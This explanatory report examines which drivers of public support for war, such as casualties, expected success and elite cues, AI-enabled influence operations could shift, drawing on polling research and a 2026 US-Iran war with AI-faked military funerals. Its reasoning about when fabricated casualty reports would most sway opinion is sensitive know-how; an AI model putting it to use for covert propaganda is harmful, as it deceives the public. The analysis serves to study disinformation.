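# Which Drivers of Wartime Public Opinion AI Influence Operations Could Shift

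## What support for a war means and what an influence operation tries to change

Public support for a war is the share of a country's population that backs a military operation. It changes with soldiers' deaths, the prospect of victory, the justice of the cause, the statements of political leaders and the war's burdens on people at home. Warring governments have long tried to raise it among their own citizens and lower it among the enemy's. They can now do this with generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound and video on request.

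The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers an example. By mid-March, at least 13 American service members had died in it. Meanwhile, Facebook and TikTok users were watching videos of American military funerals that never took place, with rows of flag-draped coffins and weeping children. One clip of a toddler crying "Daddy" beside a coffin reached 1.1 million views. PolitiFact's *Video of toddler crying over US service member killed in Iran* concluded that the clip was very likely AI-generated, and that none of the seven dead whose remains had come home by then had left a toddler behind. *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026), by Cyabra, a firm that sells monitoring of online manipulation, traced more than 40 million views of such material to 47 fake accounts and tied them to networks aligned with Iran. On 11 March, *Americans’ opinions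 on the Iran War* (Sanders, 2026) described a public already split along party lines, with opponents outnumbering supporters in most polls. The view counts measure exposure and don't show whether any viewer's opinion of the war changed.

Leaders in democracies have two reasons to heed public opinion on war. An incumbent who defies the public over the use of force may suffer politically, and voters can choose a replacement whose policy they prefer. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, found support for both mechanisms in experiments with Israeli parliamentarians and with Israeli and American citizens. Yet some wars continue despite public opposition. By 2005, a majority of Americans wanted a timetable for leaving Iraq, as Maxey (2025) recounts in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, and President Obama set the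 departure of combat troops for the end of 2011. About six in ten voters in the November 2026 midterm elections called the action against Iran the wrong decision, according to the Associated Press' *After midterm loss, Trump is left to weigh his next move* (2026). President Trump, whose party had just lost heavily, said he would make the same decision again.

### What the polls measure

Pollsters measure support for a war with several different questions, which can produce different results. The most common asks whether people support or approve of the operation. Even answers to this question vary. In polls taken over almost the same opening days of the Iran war, Fox News found 50 per cent approving of the military action and CNN found 41 per cent. Strength In Numbers' *All the polls on the U.S. war in Iran so far* (2026), an issue of a polling newsletter, relays one explanation. Fox first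 asked several other questions about Iran, including whether it posed a real threat to national security, and 61 per cent said it did. The Trafalgar Group, whose polls lean Republican, went further by describing the operation as having "prevented Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon" before asking people's opinion of it, and found 54 per cent in favour.

Single words may also affect support for a war, though this is harder to show. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed American polls from the first two months and concluded that "war" drew less support than "military action" or "strikes". The evidence is thin because only YouGov used "war" in its regular question, and the figures cited for it date from April, when support had also slipped in other polls. In March, a YouGov question about "attacks on Iran" found 35 per cent support, one point more than a question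 about "the war with Iran" found three weeks later.

A second kind of question asks whether the country made the right or wrong decision in using force. Because it concerns a past choice, a person can call the decision wrong and still want the armed forces to finish the job. Daniller (2026), in *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran*, reports that the Pew Research Center asked separately about the decision and about Trump's handling of the conflict, and found a majority against him on each. The format of the answers affects the results. Pew found 59 per cent choosing "wrong" and 38 "right" in March, while CBS and YouGov, asking almost the same question in April, found 51 and 30. Nearly a fifth of the CBS sample did not know, whereas about 3 per cent of Pew's took neither side. Among people who did take a side, the share choosing "wrong" was 61 per cent in the Pew poll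 and 63 in the CBS one, so the eight-point difference is not good evidence that opposition fell.

Neither question measures what people want to happen next. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) describes a survey published in December in which approval of the action against Iran had slipped in recent months, while a majority wanted to expand the air campaign. So a message that lowered approval of the war would not necessarily have created pressure to end it.

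Casualty tolerance is the number of deaths among its own soldiers that a person says a military goal is worth. If each person has such a limit, T, then the share still in favour after n deaths is the share of people whose T is at least n, so support falls as n rises. False messages could inflate the n that people believe, or lower T by making each death weigh more. The fabricated funerals could do both. The model is a simplification, because hardly anyone has a fixed number in mind, and the figure a person gives depends on the goal and the chance of reaching it. Polls during a war usually ask a cruder question. The *Washington Post* poll in SSRS's *What do Americans think about the U.S. war with Iran* (2026) asked in early March whether the number of American casualties, which then included seven deaths, was acceptable. Most people answered no. Their answers show that the war had already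 passed their limit, but the poll didn't measure where other people's limits lie.

The rally effect is a short rise in a leader's approval at the start of a war or crisis. Approval is a separate measure from support for the war. The political scientist John Mueller made the effect well known in the early 1970s. Ramsay and Gallagher cite a 26-point jump for President Carter after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and a 39-point jump for President George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trump's approval did not rise this way in 2026. Maxey attributes early surges in support for a war to scarce information, little dissent in the news and a stronger sense of national identity, and expects the surges to fade as the costs become visible and the White House loses its advantage in information.

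### The drivers

A driver is anything that raises or lowers support for a war. Six of them recur in the research.

- Own casualties: the deaths and injuries of a country's own soldiers. Maxey calls them the most tangible cost of a war for the public at home. They can reach people as a national total, as a death in their own district or as a picture of a coffin.

- Expected success: the belief that the war will in the end be won or achieve its aims. It is a forecast, and it differs from a judgement of how the fighting is going today. In Pew's March poll 54 per cent thought the Iran campaign was going at least "somewhat well", and 54 per cent also expected it to last more than six months.

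- Legitimacy: the belief that a war is justified and that the country is fighting it in an acceptable way. Pollsters approach the first part by asking whether the enemy posed an imminent threat, whether diplomacy had run its course or whether Congress should have voted. The second part turns largely on civilian deaths and on whether people think their own forces are trying to avoid them.

- Elite cues: signals from politicians, generals or other prominent figures that people use as a shortcut to their own opinion. Someone with no time to study Iran can still know what a trusted senator thinks. When Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his own party's losses, a remark at the head of ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026), Republican voters received a cue that cut against the president's.

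- The views of people around one: what friends, relatives, colleagues and people of one's own kind seem to think. Online, a person infers much of this from comments, shares and likes, and fake accounts can manufacture all of those.

- Costs at home: higher prices, taxes, a weaker economy or a greater risk of terrorism. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil tankers, raised fuel prices, and most Americans heard about the war at the petrol pump as well as on the news.

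These drivers overlap. Maxey argues that in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the effect of military deaths depended on whether people thought the war was legitimate and likely to succeed. Scholars have argued about which driver matters most since the polls of the Korean War. Poll questions can also introduce a driver by accident. Ramsay and Gallagher put most questions that named Trump in a separate section, because his name is an elite cue and can lead people to answer based on their view of him.

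### Influence operations and what generative AI adds

An influence operation is an organised effort, often with its source hidden, to change what a target public believes or does. Open propaganda has a visible source, as when the White House posted videos of air strikes cut together with film clips. Iran has run covert operations for years. By 2011, according to PolitiFact, it had recruited thousands of people trained in blogging and media production and was opening Facebook and Twitter accounts that did not disclose their link to the state. Darren Linvill of Clemson University says operators build accounts by hand, establish them in particular online communities and later use the standing they have gained there to push Iran's agenda.

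Changing minds is only one possible aim of an influence operation. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study of more than 9,000 posts on the social network Bluesky, identified Iranian messages that seemed designed to deepen existing divisions. Such an operation could succeed without changing the average level of support for a war.

Intent is the hard part of the definition to establish. Hafiz Malik, a computer engineer whom PolitiFact consulted about the toddler video, pointed out that emotional clips make money by attracting clicks. One page that posted the video described its output as "fictional content for a real cause". Cyabra's attribution to Iran-aligned networks rests on shared hashtags, near-identical captions and bursts of simultaneous posting. These are signs of coordination, but a clickbait business running many pages could produce some of the same patterns.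 Some of the fake funerals were probably part of an influence operation and others were probably made for money, and a viewer could not have told which were which.

An AI influence operation uses generative AI to write, translate, illustrate, target or run its messages. The clearest benefit is volume. Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content* (2026) estimates that hundreds of videos came from two or three underlying prompts. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* quotes a BBC journalist who thought, five days into the war, that it might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes. AI can also translate one script for many countries. Cyabra found that much of the material about American military targets was in Spanish, though it does not establish that AI did the translating.

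AI lets an operation make realistic pictures and video that look like evidence. *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian state-linked newspaper, posted AI-generated satellite images of a wrecked American radar in Qatar to an audience of almost a million. The same technology also helps wrongdoers deny true pictures, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. After an American strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in the Iranian city of Minab, opposition and diaspora accounts dismissed authentic photographs of the victims as AI-made because, for instance, the lighting looked too good. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) starts from the Minab strike and describes more broadly how the technology feeds doubt about documented killings.

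Finally, AI lets an operation hold conversations, in which a chatbot answers one person's objections as they come up and chooses its next argument accordingly. A leaflet or a broadcast cannot do this. Cyabra describes no example of it in the Iranian campaign, whose accounts posted videos and flooded the comments beneath them.

### Four questions to put to each driver

How far an AI influence operation could shift a driver depends on more than the quality of its messages. Four questions help sort the drivers.

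1. Can the public check the claim against events? Anyone who buys fuel knows its price. A false claim about deaths collides with a published toll and with named soldiers, although the collision may come late: Task & Purpose, a military news site, noted that corrections of false reports, among them an Iranian official's claim to have captured American troops, came at best hours afterwards. A claim that the war will be lost in two years has no event to collide with yet. Checking also depends on access, and commercial satellite firms restricted their images of the Middle East during the Iran war.

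2. Who else controls the information? A covert operation competes with governments, party leaders, journalists and bereaved families, and its rivals are stronger on some subjects than on others. The Pentagon announces American deaths. Over two decades of war, Maxey argues, the White House also developed ways to make those deaths less visible. No foreign operation can decide what a senator will say in public about the war, though it can fake a recording of it.

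3. How settled are people's views already? Ramsay and Gallagher think that majority attitudes to the Iran war were in place almost at once. Some of their own figures show more room on particular points. In the war's first two days a third of Americans were unsure whether the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy, and in April 41 per cent thought it too soon to judge whether the action had succeeded. An undecided answer can come from a person open to persuasion or from one who is not paying attention, and a poll seldom separates the two.

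4. How long would a change last? An experiment may measure an opinion minutes after someone reads a message, whereas a war can go on for years and bring fresh news every day. A brief change can still matter if a decision falls inside it. In October 2001, 90 per cent of Americans approved of military action in Afghanistan. That near-unanimity did not last, but the authorisation to use force that Congress had passed in the same weeks after the September attacks outlived it, and American forces were still relying on it against the Islamic State in Syria in 2017.

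## Polls and casualty counts from Korea to Iraq

The modern argument over casualties and public opinion began with political scientist John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), which compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars with the running total of American casualties. Support fell quickly in Korea and slowly in Vietnam, but Mueller concluded that both declines followed the same rule once he counted casualties in the right way. Later scholars have disputed the rule, criticized it for leaving out certain beliefs, and questioned whether casualties caused the decline at all. The dispute matters for influence operations because a false report of deaths can lower support only if people's beliefs about deaths affect it.

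### Mueller's logarithmic rule

Mueller relied mainly on a Gallup question that asked whether the United States had made a mistake in going into the war, and he counted "no" as support. He assumed that people notice small losses at the start of a war and only large ones towards its end. Miller (2007), in *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, reprints the passage that puts this into numbers. A rise from 100 casualties to 1,000 should matter as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000, and far more than a rise from 10,000 to 10,900. Logarithms have this property, because they turn equal multiples into equal steps. As a formula, the rule is:

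S = a − b × log₁₀(C)

S is the percentage of the public that supports the war, C is the number of American casualties so far, and a is the starting level of support. The slope, b, is how many percentage points support falls each time C grows tenfold. Mueller estimated b at about 15 for both wars.

With b at 15, each tenfold increase in casualties adds one to the logarithm and lowers support by 15 points. A rise from 10,000 to 100,000 therefore has the same effect as a rise from 100 to 1,000, although it involves a hundred times as many people. Any doubling lowers support by about 4.5 points. An additional 900 casualties lower support by 15 points when the total is 100, but by about half a point when it is 10,000. Mueller's C included the wounded and missing as well as the dead, but the arithmetic is the same for deaths alone so long as they remain a constant share of the total.

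The rule also implies a pattern in how casualty tolerance varies from person to person. If support falls by 15 points with each tenfold rise in casualties, then about 15 per cent of the public must have a limit between 100 and 1,000 casualties, another 15 per cent between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on. In a later article quoted by Econlib, Mueller gave a similar explanation, that a war loses its reluctant supporters quickly and the decline slows as it reaches the harder core.

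Taken literally, the rule implies that the first weeks of a war are the best time to spread false reports of deaths. In mid-March 2026 the true toll was 13. If fabricated funerals had persuaded everyone that it was 26, the rule predicts that support would have fallen by 4.5 points. With a true toll of 20,000, 13 invented deaths would lower support by less than a hundredth of a point.

The evidence for Mueller's rule does not support that calculation. He fitted the formula to official totals in wars with tens of thousands of casualties, and he had no measure of how many casualties people believed there had been. Politics also affects how official totals reach the public. Casey (2010), in *Casualty reporting and domestic support for war*, points out that the American military decides when to release casualty figures and to whom, and that politicians can attack the way it does so. He shows that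 during the Korean War the public got the figures from officials and, at times, from the officials' critics.

The rule also fits some wars badly. In early 1944 Gallup asked Americans whether they expected to feel in later years that entering the Second World War had been a mistake. Only 14 per cent said yes and 77 per cent said no, a better result for the government than in Korea or Vietnam. Mueller found less favorable results in other wartime polls. In June 1942 just 53 per cent felt they had a clear idea of what the war was about, and in early 1944 more than 20 per cent would have accepted a peace that left Hitler holding what he had. But these polls don't show support falling steadily as deaths accumulated.

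Iraq departed from the rule in the opposite direction. By early 2005, when about 1,500 Americans had died there, more than half the public called the war a mistake. In Vietnam, the public did not reach that point until nearly 20,000 Americans had died. By Mueller's slope, that difference in deaths corresponds to a drop of about 17 points in support, so something other than the death toll must have made Americans turn against the Iraq war sooner.

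One possible repair is to keep casualties as the main explanation but count them differently. Mueller's formula predicts the same support in any two publics with the same cumulative casualties, even if one has just had a quiet year and the other a terrible month. Gartner and Segura reanalysed his polls in *War, casualties, and public opinion* and found that recent losses also matter when casualties are accelerating. Their result implies that a sudden run of deaths late in a war affects support more than Mueller's formula predicts.

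### Stakes and leaders' agreement

Eric Larson's RAND study *Casualties and Consensus* (1996) examined public support for the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, Panama, the Gulf War of 1991 and Somalia. He found that support depended on how much people thought was at stake, how likely they thought success was, and how many casualties they expected or had already seen. People were more willing to accept losses when they thought the stakes were high and success was likely. Political leaders influenced all three beliefs, and the "consensus" of the title is agreement among those leaders. When leaders of both parties call a war vital, people hear little reason to think the losses are too high, but when leaders disagree, opponents can cite each new death as an argument against the war.

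Mueller's later *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000) compared the value the public placed on each American deployment since 1941 with the number of deaths it seemed ready to accept. He judged from polls that Americans would have tolerated between 1,000 and 2,000 battle deaths to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, far fewer than they had accepted in Korea or Vietnam. He thought they would tolerate even fewer in operations such as the 1983 peacekeeping mission in Lebanon. He also thought that perceived stakes could shrink during a war, as they did in Vietnam after American troops arrived, partly because a coup in 1965 pulled Indonesia away from communism and China turned inward. Falling support might therefore reflect lower perceived stakes as well as rising deaths.

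Two episodes in Mueller's survey show that news of losses doesn't always push people towards withdrawal. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon, the share of poll respondents who wanted to send more troops rose sharply. The rise faded within days, and the share who wanted to leave grew considerably over the following weeks. After a 1993 battle in Somalia killed 18 Americans, many people wanted the troops home, but several polls found that they wanted a soldier held by the Somalis recovered first. If the Somali case is any guide, Americans who believed the Iranian official's false claim to have captured American troops might have become less willing to stop fighting.

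Larson returned to the subject with Bogdan Savych in a second RAND monograph, *American Public Support for U.S. Military Operations from Mogadishu to Baghdad* (2005), which drew on about 100 opinion surveys of operations from Somalia to Iraq. Larson called the perceived importance of the stakes "the key belief predicting support", according to RAND's *Americans Will Back Military Action Overseas* (2005). Americans were much more willing to accept casualties in the campaigns after the 11 September 2001 attacks than in any operation of the 1990s. They had wanted to leave Somalia after 18 deaths, but in mid-September 2001, according to a Cato Institute paper on American casualty aversion, 77 per cent favoured military action, including ground troops, against those responsible for the attacks even if thousands of American troops became casualties.

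Larson and Savych's monograph gives reason to doubt that shifting public opinion will shift policy. They observed that a lack of majority support had not stopped presidents from launching military operations in the past, and they did not expect it to be much of a barrier in the future.

The perceived stakes of a war depend partly on the facts and partly on how they are described. It is hard to change how serious an attack on American soil seems, but the importance of a civil war abroad is easier to dispute because few people know enough to question what a politician says about it. Larson's evidence suggests that people mostly rely on national leaders for such judgments. Anonymous social media accounts lack those leaders' standing.

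### Whether the war looks right and winnable

In *Success Matters* (2005), an article on Iraq, Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued that Americans' tolerance for casualties varies with two beliefs, whether going to war was right and whether the war will succeed. The influence of each belief depends on the other, but expected success had the larger effect on how many deaths people would accept. So a person who thinks the war was a mistake but expects it to succeed may tolerate more deaths than a person who thinks it just but hopeless.

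Gelpi and his colleagues first reanalysed published polls, using President Bush's approval ratings to measure opinion, and divided the war into three phases. During the invasion in the spring of 2003, deaths did not lower approval. During the occupation that followed, up to the transfer of sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004, approval fell as deaths rose. After the transfer, Americans continued to die, but the deaths no longer lowered approval. The researchers concluded that casualties hurt the president only when the public doubted that the war was making progress.

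They then ran their own surveys during the war, asking each respondent whether invading had been right, whether the United States would succeed and how many American military deaths they would accept to achieve its aims. This second part is more relevant here because it measures casualty tolerance directly and compares individuals. The first part relies on presidential approval, which also responds to the economy and everything else a president does.

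A letter in the published correspondence *Casualties and Polls* called the division into phases artificial and questioned the findings on that basis. The boundaries follow official milestones, and the public's hopes may not have changed on the same dates. The third phase also overlapped with a presidential election campaign, when many voters were deciding what they thought of Bush for reasons that had little to do with each week's deaths.

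If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right, the public's expectation of success deserves particular attention in assessing influence operations. A forecast of defeat is hard to check against events, and it affects how people react to every later death. An operation that spread hopelessness could therefore make true casualty reports erode support for the war further, without inventing any deaths. This argument holds only if belief in success is a cause of support.

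### Berinsky's account: people follow their party's leaders

Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, doubts that most people weigh a war's costs against its benefits. In *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007) and, at greater length, *In Time of War* (2009), he argued that people take positions similar to those of politicians they already trust. When those politicians agree about a war, the public gives them wide latitude to fight it, and when they disagree, the public divides along the same lines. Support did respond to direct attacks on the country, such as Pearl Harbor, but otherwise it mostly followed the "ebb and flow of partisan and group-based political conflict", a phrase MIT Political Science quotes from him.

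The theory can be tested with polls, because people who follow politics closely hear more from leaders than people who don't. If leaders of both parties support a war, attentive people should support it more than inattentive people do, whichever party they favour. If the leaders are split, attentive Republicans and Democrats should be further apart than inattentive ones. The model comes from John Zaller's work in the early 1990s. He applied it to Vietnam and attributed the loss of public support to the collapse of agreement among leaders.

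Berinsky found that well-informed Americans divided over war when their political leaders did and converged when their leaders agreed. Before Pearl Harbor, American leaders openly disagreed about the war in Europe, as did the best-informed supporters and opponents of President Roosevelt. After the United States entered the war and leading Republicans backed it, the views of informed people in the two camps converged. Support held through the years when American deaths rose fastest. In the Iraq war, the parties disagreed and the views of Democrats and Republicans diverged, with the widest gap among those who knew most about politics.

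Berinsky also asked Americans how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq. According to Sidman and Norpoth's *Fighting to win* (2012), the guesses differed wildly, and their accuracy had almost nothing to do with people's opinion of the war. An experiment in which Berinsky told some respondents the true figure gave a similar result. These findings count against any version of Mueller's rule in which people respond to the toll itself, since many of them did not know it even roughly. They count equally against the idea that false casualty figures would change many minds about a war. They leave open whether a particular death, with a name and a face, affects opinion differently from a number.

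The account had one evident difficulty with Iraq, where many Democratic voters opposed the invasion even though Democratic leaders in Washington said little against it beforehand. Berinsky answered that a cue can work in reverse, so knowing that Bush wanted the war was enough for a Democrat who distrusted him to oppose it. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino argued instead that some Democrats and independents followed foreign leaders, whose opposition American news programmes had widely reported. *Partisan Identity and Foreign Policy*, a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes this as a qualification about one war that leaves Berinsky's central claim intact.

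If Hayes and Guardino's finding holds, foreigners can have some influence over American opinion, but of a limited kind. The leaders in their study were well-known heads of government who opposed the war on the evening news under their own names, which a covert network cannot do.

Zaller, reviewing decades of research, counts Berinsky's book among the most persuasive evidence that political leaders shape public opinion. He is not a neutral judge, because the book supports a model he devised. But he also concedes that other parts of his original argument need restating, which makes his praise for the evidence on leaders more credible.

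### Is belief in success a cause or a symptom?

Berinsky's account directly challenges the research on success. In a 2007 review, he and James Druckman argued that people's judgements of how a war is going may follow from their view of the war. Someone who dislikes the president and his war will tend to say that it is failing, while a loyal supporter will tend to say that it is on course, perhaps without having thought much about it. Surveys will then show a close correlation between support for the war and optimism about it, just as they would if optimism produced support.

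Gelpi and Reifler stood by their claim in a 2008 reply whose title ends with "Success Still Matters". The two sides agreed that the answers were correlated but disagreed about how to interpret the correlation. A single survey cannot settle that disagreement because it records both answers at the same time.

If hope of success produces support for a war, an influence operation that destroys hope also lowers support. If hope is a symptom of support, people who become convinced that the war is going badly may go on supporting it because their party's leaders do. They may also refuse to be convinced, since what they say about the war's progress expresses whose side they are on. Both processes probably occur, so it is useful to know how much hope affects support. One way to estimate this is to find an event that abruptly changed the prospects of victory and see whether support changed too.

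### A second look at Korea and Vietnam

Andrew Sidman and Helmut Norpoth reanalyzed the two wars Mueller had studied, using more polls and a better method. They objected that his measure, cumulative casualties, can only go up. If support is higher at the start of a war than at the end, it will be correlated with anything that accumulates over the same period, even if the two are unrelated.

The usual remedy is to account for how one month's support resembles the last month's, so that twenty polls in a row do not count as twenty independent pieces of evidence. But nobody polled every month. Mueller had 25 Korean polls, which by Sidman and Norpoth's count covered 20 of the 39 months he studied, and 24 Vietnam polls spread over 73 months. Sidman and Norpoth filled some gaps with similar questions, adjusting the results to make them comparable. For instance, they subtracted 18 points from support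 on the question of whether the United States had been "right or wrong" to send troops to Korea, because it drew much more support than the "mistake" question. For months that still had no poll, they used Kalman filtering, which estimates missing values from the available ones without treating the estimates as extra data.

Their results below show the change in support, in percentage points, for each tenfold rise in American deaths. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

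| What the model includes | Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | −20.5 (4.6) | −9.6 (1.1) |
| Deaths, allowing for the link between one month and the next | −16.0 (11.2) | −9.2 (2.2) |
| The same, plus turning points and a new president | +1.6 (14.5) | −3.6 (1.9) |

Mueller found nearly the same slope for Korea and Vietnam, which was the most striking thing about his rule. But even the simplest model gives Korea a slope about twice Vietnam's when it uses deaths instead of all casualties and includes more polls.

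Turning points changed support more than casualties did. China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 reduced support by about 22 points. A formula based on deaths alone puts support at 52 per cent in September 1950 and 47 per cent in December, but in the polls it fell from 63 to 39 per cent. In Vietnam, the Tet Offensive, the wave of communist attacks that began on 30 January 1968, reduced support by about 3 points at once and by an estimated 14 in the long run. Before Tet, support had been steady despite three years of heavy fighting, and was the same in November 1967 as in November 1964.

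Sidman and Norpoth conclude that casualties did not erode public support in Korea and eroded it at most slightly in Vietnam. Their final estimate for Vietnam supports this fairly well, since it is about a quarter of Mueller's and precise enough to be incompatible with his. Their conclusion about Korea is too strong. The standard error there is 14.5 points, so the estimate is compatible with anything from a large loss of support to a large gain. Mueller's 15-point loss is well within that range, so the Korean data are too imprecise to test it.

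A further problem with crediting the turning points is that each one combined several events. Chinese intervention brought heavier fighting, a worse outlook and a public quarrel between President Truman and General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in Korea, all within a few months. Tet brought fierce fighting, followed by a reversal of American strategy and President Johnson's decision not to run again. A statistical control for "Tet" captures all of these events together, so its estimated effect may partly reflect casualties and partly reflect what leaders were saying.

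To show that people's outlook on the war drove their support for it, Sidman and Norpoth used two surveys that asked about both. Gallup conducted one in late February 1968, a few weeks into the Tet Offensive. About seven in ten respondents who thought the United States was making progress in Vietnam supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground. Party mattered much less. Democrats, whose own president was running the war, were barely ten points more supportive than Republicans, and among people who thought the war was being lost, Democrats and Republicans supported it at about the same low rate.

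The Korean War survey, from June 1951, asked whether MacArthur or Truman had been right about strategy. MacArthur wanted to widen the war and win it, while Truman was prepared to accept a stalemate and had dismissed him. The survey did not ask about victory itself. Support for the war was 70 per cent among those who sided with Truman and 45 per cent among those who sided with MacArthur. Sidman and Norpoth infer that MacArthur's supporters had come to see the war as a lost cause. That is a reasonable guess about many of them, but some may simply have been angry with Truman, in which case the survey measured their response to a leader.

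Sidman and Norpoth also tested Berinsky's kind of explanation. If people were following their parties, the Democrats and Republicans who paid most attention to politics should have been furthest apart, but Sidman and Norpoth detected no such pattern in Korea or Vietnam. In 1951 more Democrats sided with General MacArthur than with President Truman, a fellow Democrat. Sidman and Norpoth suggest that elite cues may govern opinion on remote questions of foreign policy, but that in a major war ordinary people feel strongly enough to judge for themselves. The timing may also matter, because the parties were much less divided over foreign policy during those two wars than they were by 2003. Berinsky's evidence of a wide party gap over Iraq and their evidence of a narrow one over Vietnam can both be correct.

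These surveys only partly answer Berinsky and Druckman's objection. The 1968 figures show that belief in progress and support went together within each party, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain the link. But a Democrat who had turned against the war for another reason, such as the draft, might still have told Gallup that it was going badly. The order of events is better evidence. In November 1967 most Americans thought the United States was making progress, but by June 1968 more thought it was losing ground than gaining it. An event changed the outlook of a large part of the public within months, and support then fell.

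The Tet Offensive changed how people understood the war, even though American and South Vietnamese forces beat the attacks back. It shocked them by showing that an enemy whom officials had described as failing could strike across the whole country. Expectations of success can therefore fall a long way without a defeat on the ground, though in this case it took a real offensive on a scale that no one could dispute.

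### What a series of polls cannot show

The dispute has lasted half a century partly because the polls cannot resolve it. Deaths, the length of the war, the outlook for victory and disagreement among politicians tend to worsen together, and a few dozen polls are too few to separate their effects. Althaus and colleagues (2014) note that researchers usually test the effect of casualties by comparing national casualty totals with national support for the war. Such data can show that support fell while deaths rose, but not whether the people who changed their minds had heard about the deaths, or what else they had heard.

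The direction of cause is also uncertain. A senator may turn against a war because his voters already have, yet the public would appear to follow him if a researcher compared his speeches with the next month's poll. Governments may also change how they fight to limit casualties and therefore opposition. Mueller reports that Bush's commanders agreed in advance to a ceiling on expected losses in the Gulf War, so the low death toll was partly a result of public opinion.

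The poll series from Korea to Iraq also contain no clean test of an influence operation. Foreign propaganda in these wars appeared alongside true reports of the same events, and none of the analyses above separates their effects. Experiments that vary the information people receive come closer to isolating a cause, as do studies that use chance differences in which deaths the news reported, such as one on the war in Afghanistan.

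### The elasticity of reality

Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling offer a way to reconcile the rival accounts, arguing that events and leaders both influence opinion but that the weight of each changes as a war goes on. Early in a war, the government knows much more than anyone else, and the public has little information to check its account against. Public perceptions can then differ greatly from events on the ground, which Baum and Groeling call the elasticity of reality. As information accumulates, this elasticity shrinks, and rival descriptions of the war begin to compete with the president's. *Reality Asserts Itself* (Baum and Groeling 2010) examined this using news coverage of Iraq from 2003 to 2007, an original survey and data from more than 200 opinion surveys.

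A simplified model shows why timing would matter. Suppose a person's impression of how a war is going is the average of all the reports she has heard. The tenth report then accounts for a tenth of her impression, and the thousandth for a thousandth. This holds whether or not the report is true, and whether it comes from the president, a newspaper or a fake account. Baum and Groeling accordingly expect both events and rhetoric to have less influence as a war goes on. A single good or bad month late in a war will change few people's minds, though a sustained change in events may eventually do so.

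This helps explain why the scholars found such different things. The public that Larson described, looking to its leaders to learn what was at stake, resembles a public at the start of a war. The Americans who gave up on victory in 1968 had three years of heavy fighting behind them, and it took a very large event to change their minds. Mueller, like Baum and Groeling, treats the opening phase as the most sensitive, but for a different reason. Mueller holds that each additional casualty reduces support most in that phase, while Baum and Groeling hold that a president is then best able to persuade the public that the casualties are worth it.

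A foreign operation would face the same conditions. It could shift people's impressions most easily in the first weeks, when the government's information advantage is greatest and the news closely follows what officials say. The government later loses that advantage, but by then people have received many reports, true and false, so each new false one has less effect.

The Iran war may not follow this pattern. Majority attitudes formed quickly and without a rally for Trump, which suggests that many Americans judged the war by their existing view of him. Their beliefs about what was happening in the war, such as whether the action had succeeded, were less fixed, and Baum and Groeling's theory concerns beliefs of this kind. Whether changing these beliefs would also have changed support for the war depends on the question that divided Gelpi and Reifler from Berinsky and Druckman.

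## Natural experiments on news coverage of soldiers' deaths

Comparing interviews a few days apart helps separate the effect of soldiers' deaths from that of a war's other setbacks, which polls from different months cannot do. A pollster may need several weeks to question a thousand people, and soldiers die in some of those weeks and not in others. Because the pollster and the attackers do not know each other's plans, chance decides who answers just after a death, much as a coin toss would in a planned experiment. Researchers call this a natural experiment. If people who answered after a deadly week are keener to bring the troops home than people in the same country who answered after a quiet one, the deaths are the likely reason, because the length of the war and the parties' positions hardly changed in between.

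### Afghanistan, 2007 to 2011

In *Losing on the Home Front?*, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the war in Afghanistan. They used about 26,700 interviews from Pew's yearly international surveys in nine countries that had sent troops: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. Pew asked whether the United States and NATO should keep their troops in Afghanistan until the situation had stabilised or remove them as soon as possible. Unlike the usual wartime poll questions, this one is about what should happen next.

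For each respondent, the researchers counted the country's soldiers who had died in combat in the seven days before the interview. In simplified form, they estimated:

W = α × D + personal characteristics + level for that country and year

W is 1 if the person wants the troops out and 0 if not. D is the number of deaths, and α is the change in W associated with each additional death. The last term gives each country its own baseline for each year, so the method compares a Pole in 2010 only with other Poles in 2010. This removes lasting differences between countries and between years. The researchers ran the same calculation on the number of articles mentioning Afghanistan or Kabul in major newspapers.

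The table shows the effect of one additional death. Changes in opinion are in percentage points, from a baseline of 54 per cent in favour of withdrawal. Changes in coverage are in standard deviations of the article count. Standard errors are in brackets.

| One more death | Support for withdrawal | Newspaper coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Own soldier, in combat, past week | +0.8 (0.3) | +0.11 (0.04) |
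| Own soldier, by accident or natural causes, past week | −0.6 (0.8) | −0.04 (0.06) |
| Allied soldier, in combat, past week | +0.2 (0.1) | +0.03 (0.02) |
| Own soldier, in combat, following week | 0.0 (0.2) | 0.00 (0.04) |

The bottom row is a check on the method. Deaths in the week after the interview could not have influenced people's answers, and they showed no effect. If the interviews had fallen in periods when the war was going badly in general, the later deaths would probably have shown an effect too.

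Fetzer and colleagues explain the other rows by what the public can infer from each death. A soldier's death in combat is a loss and also a sign that the enemy is fighting effectively. A fatal road accident is a loss but gives little evidence of who is winning. An allied soldier's death suggests that the ally may leave, which is a weaker signal. On this reading, deaths lower support partly by lowering the public's expectation of success.

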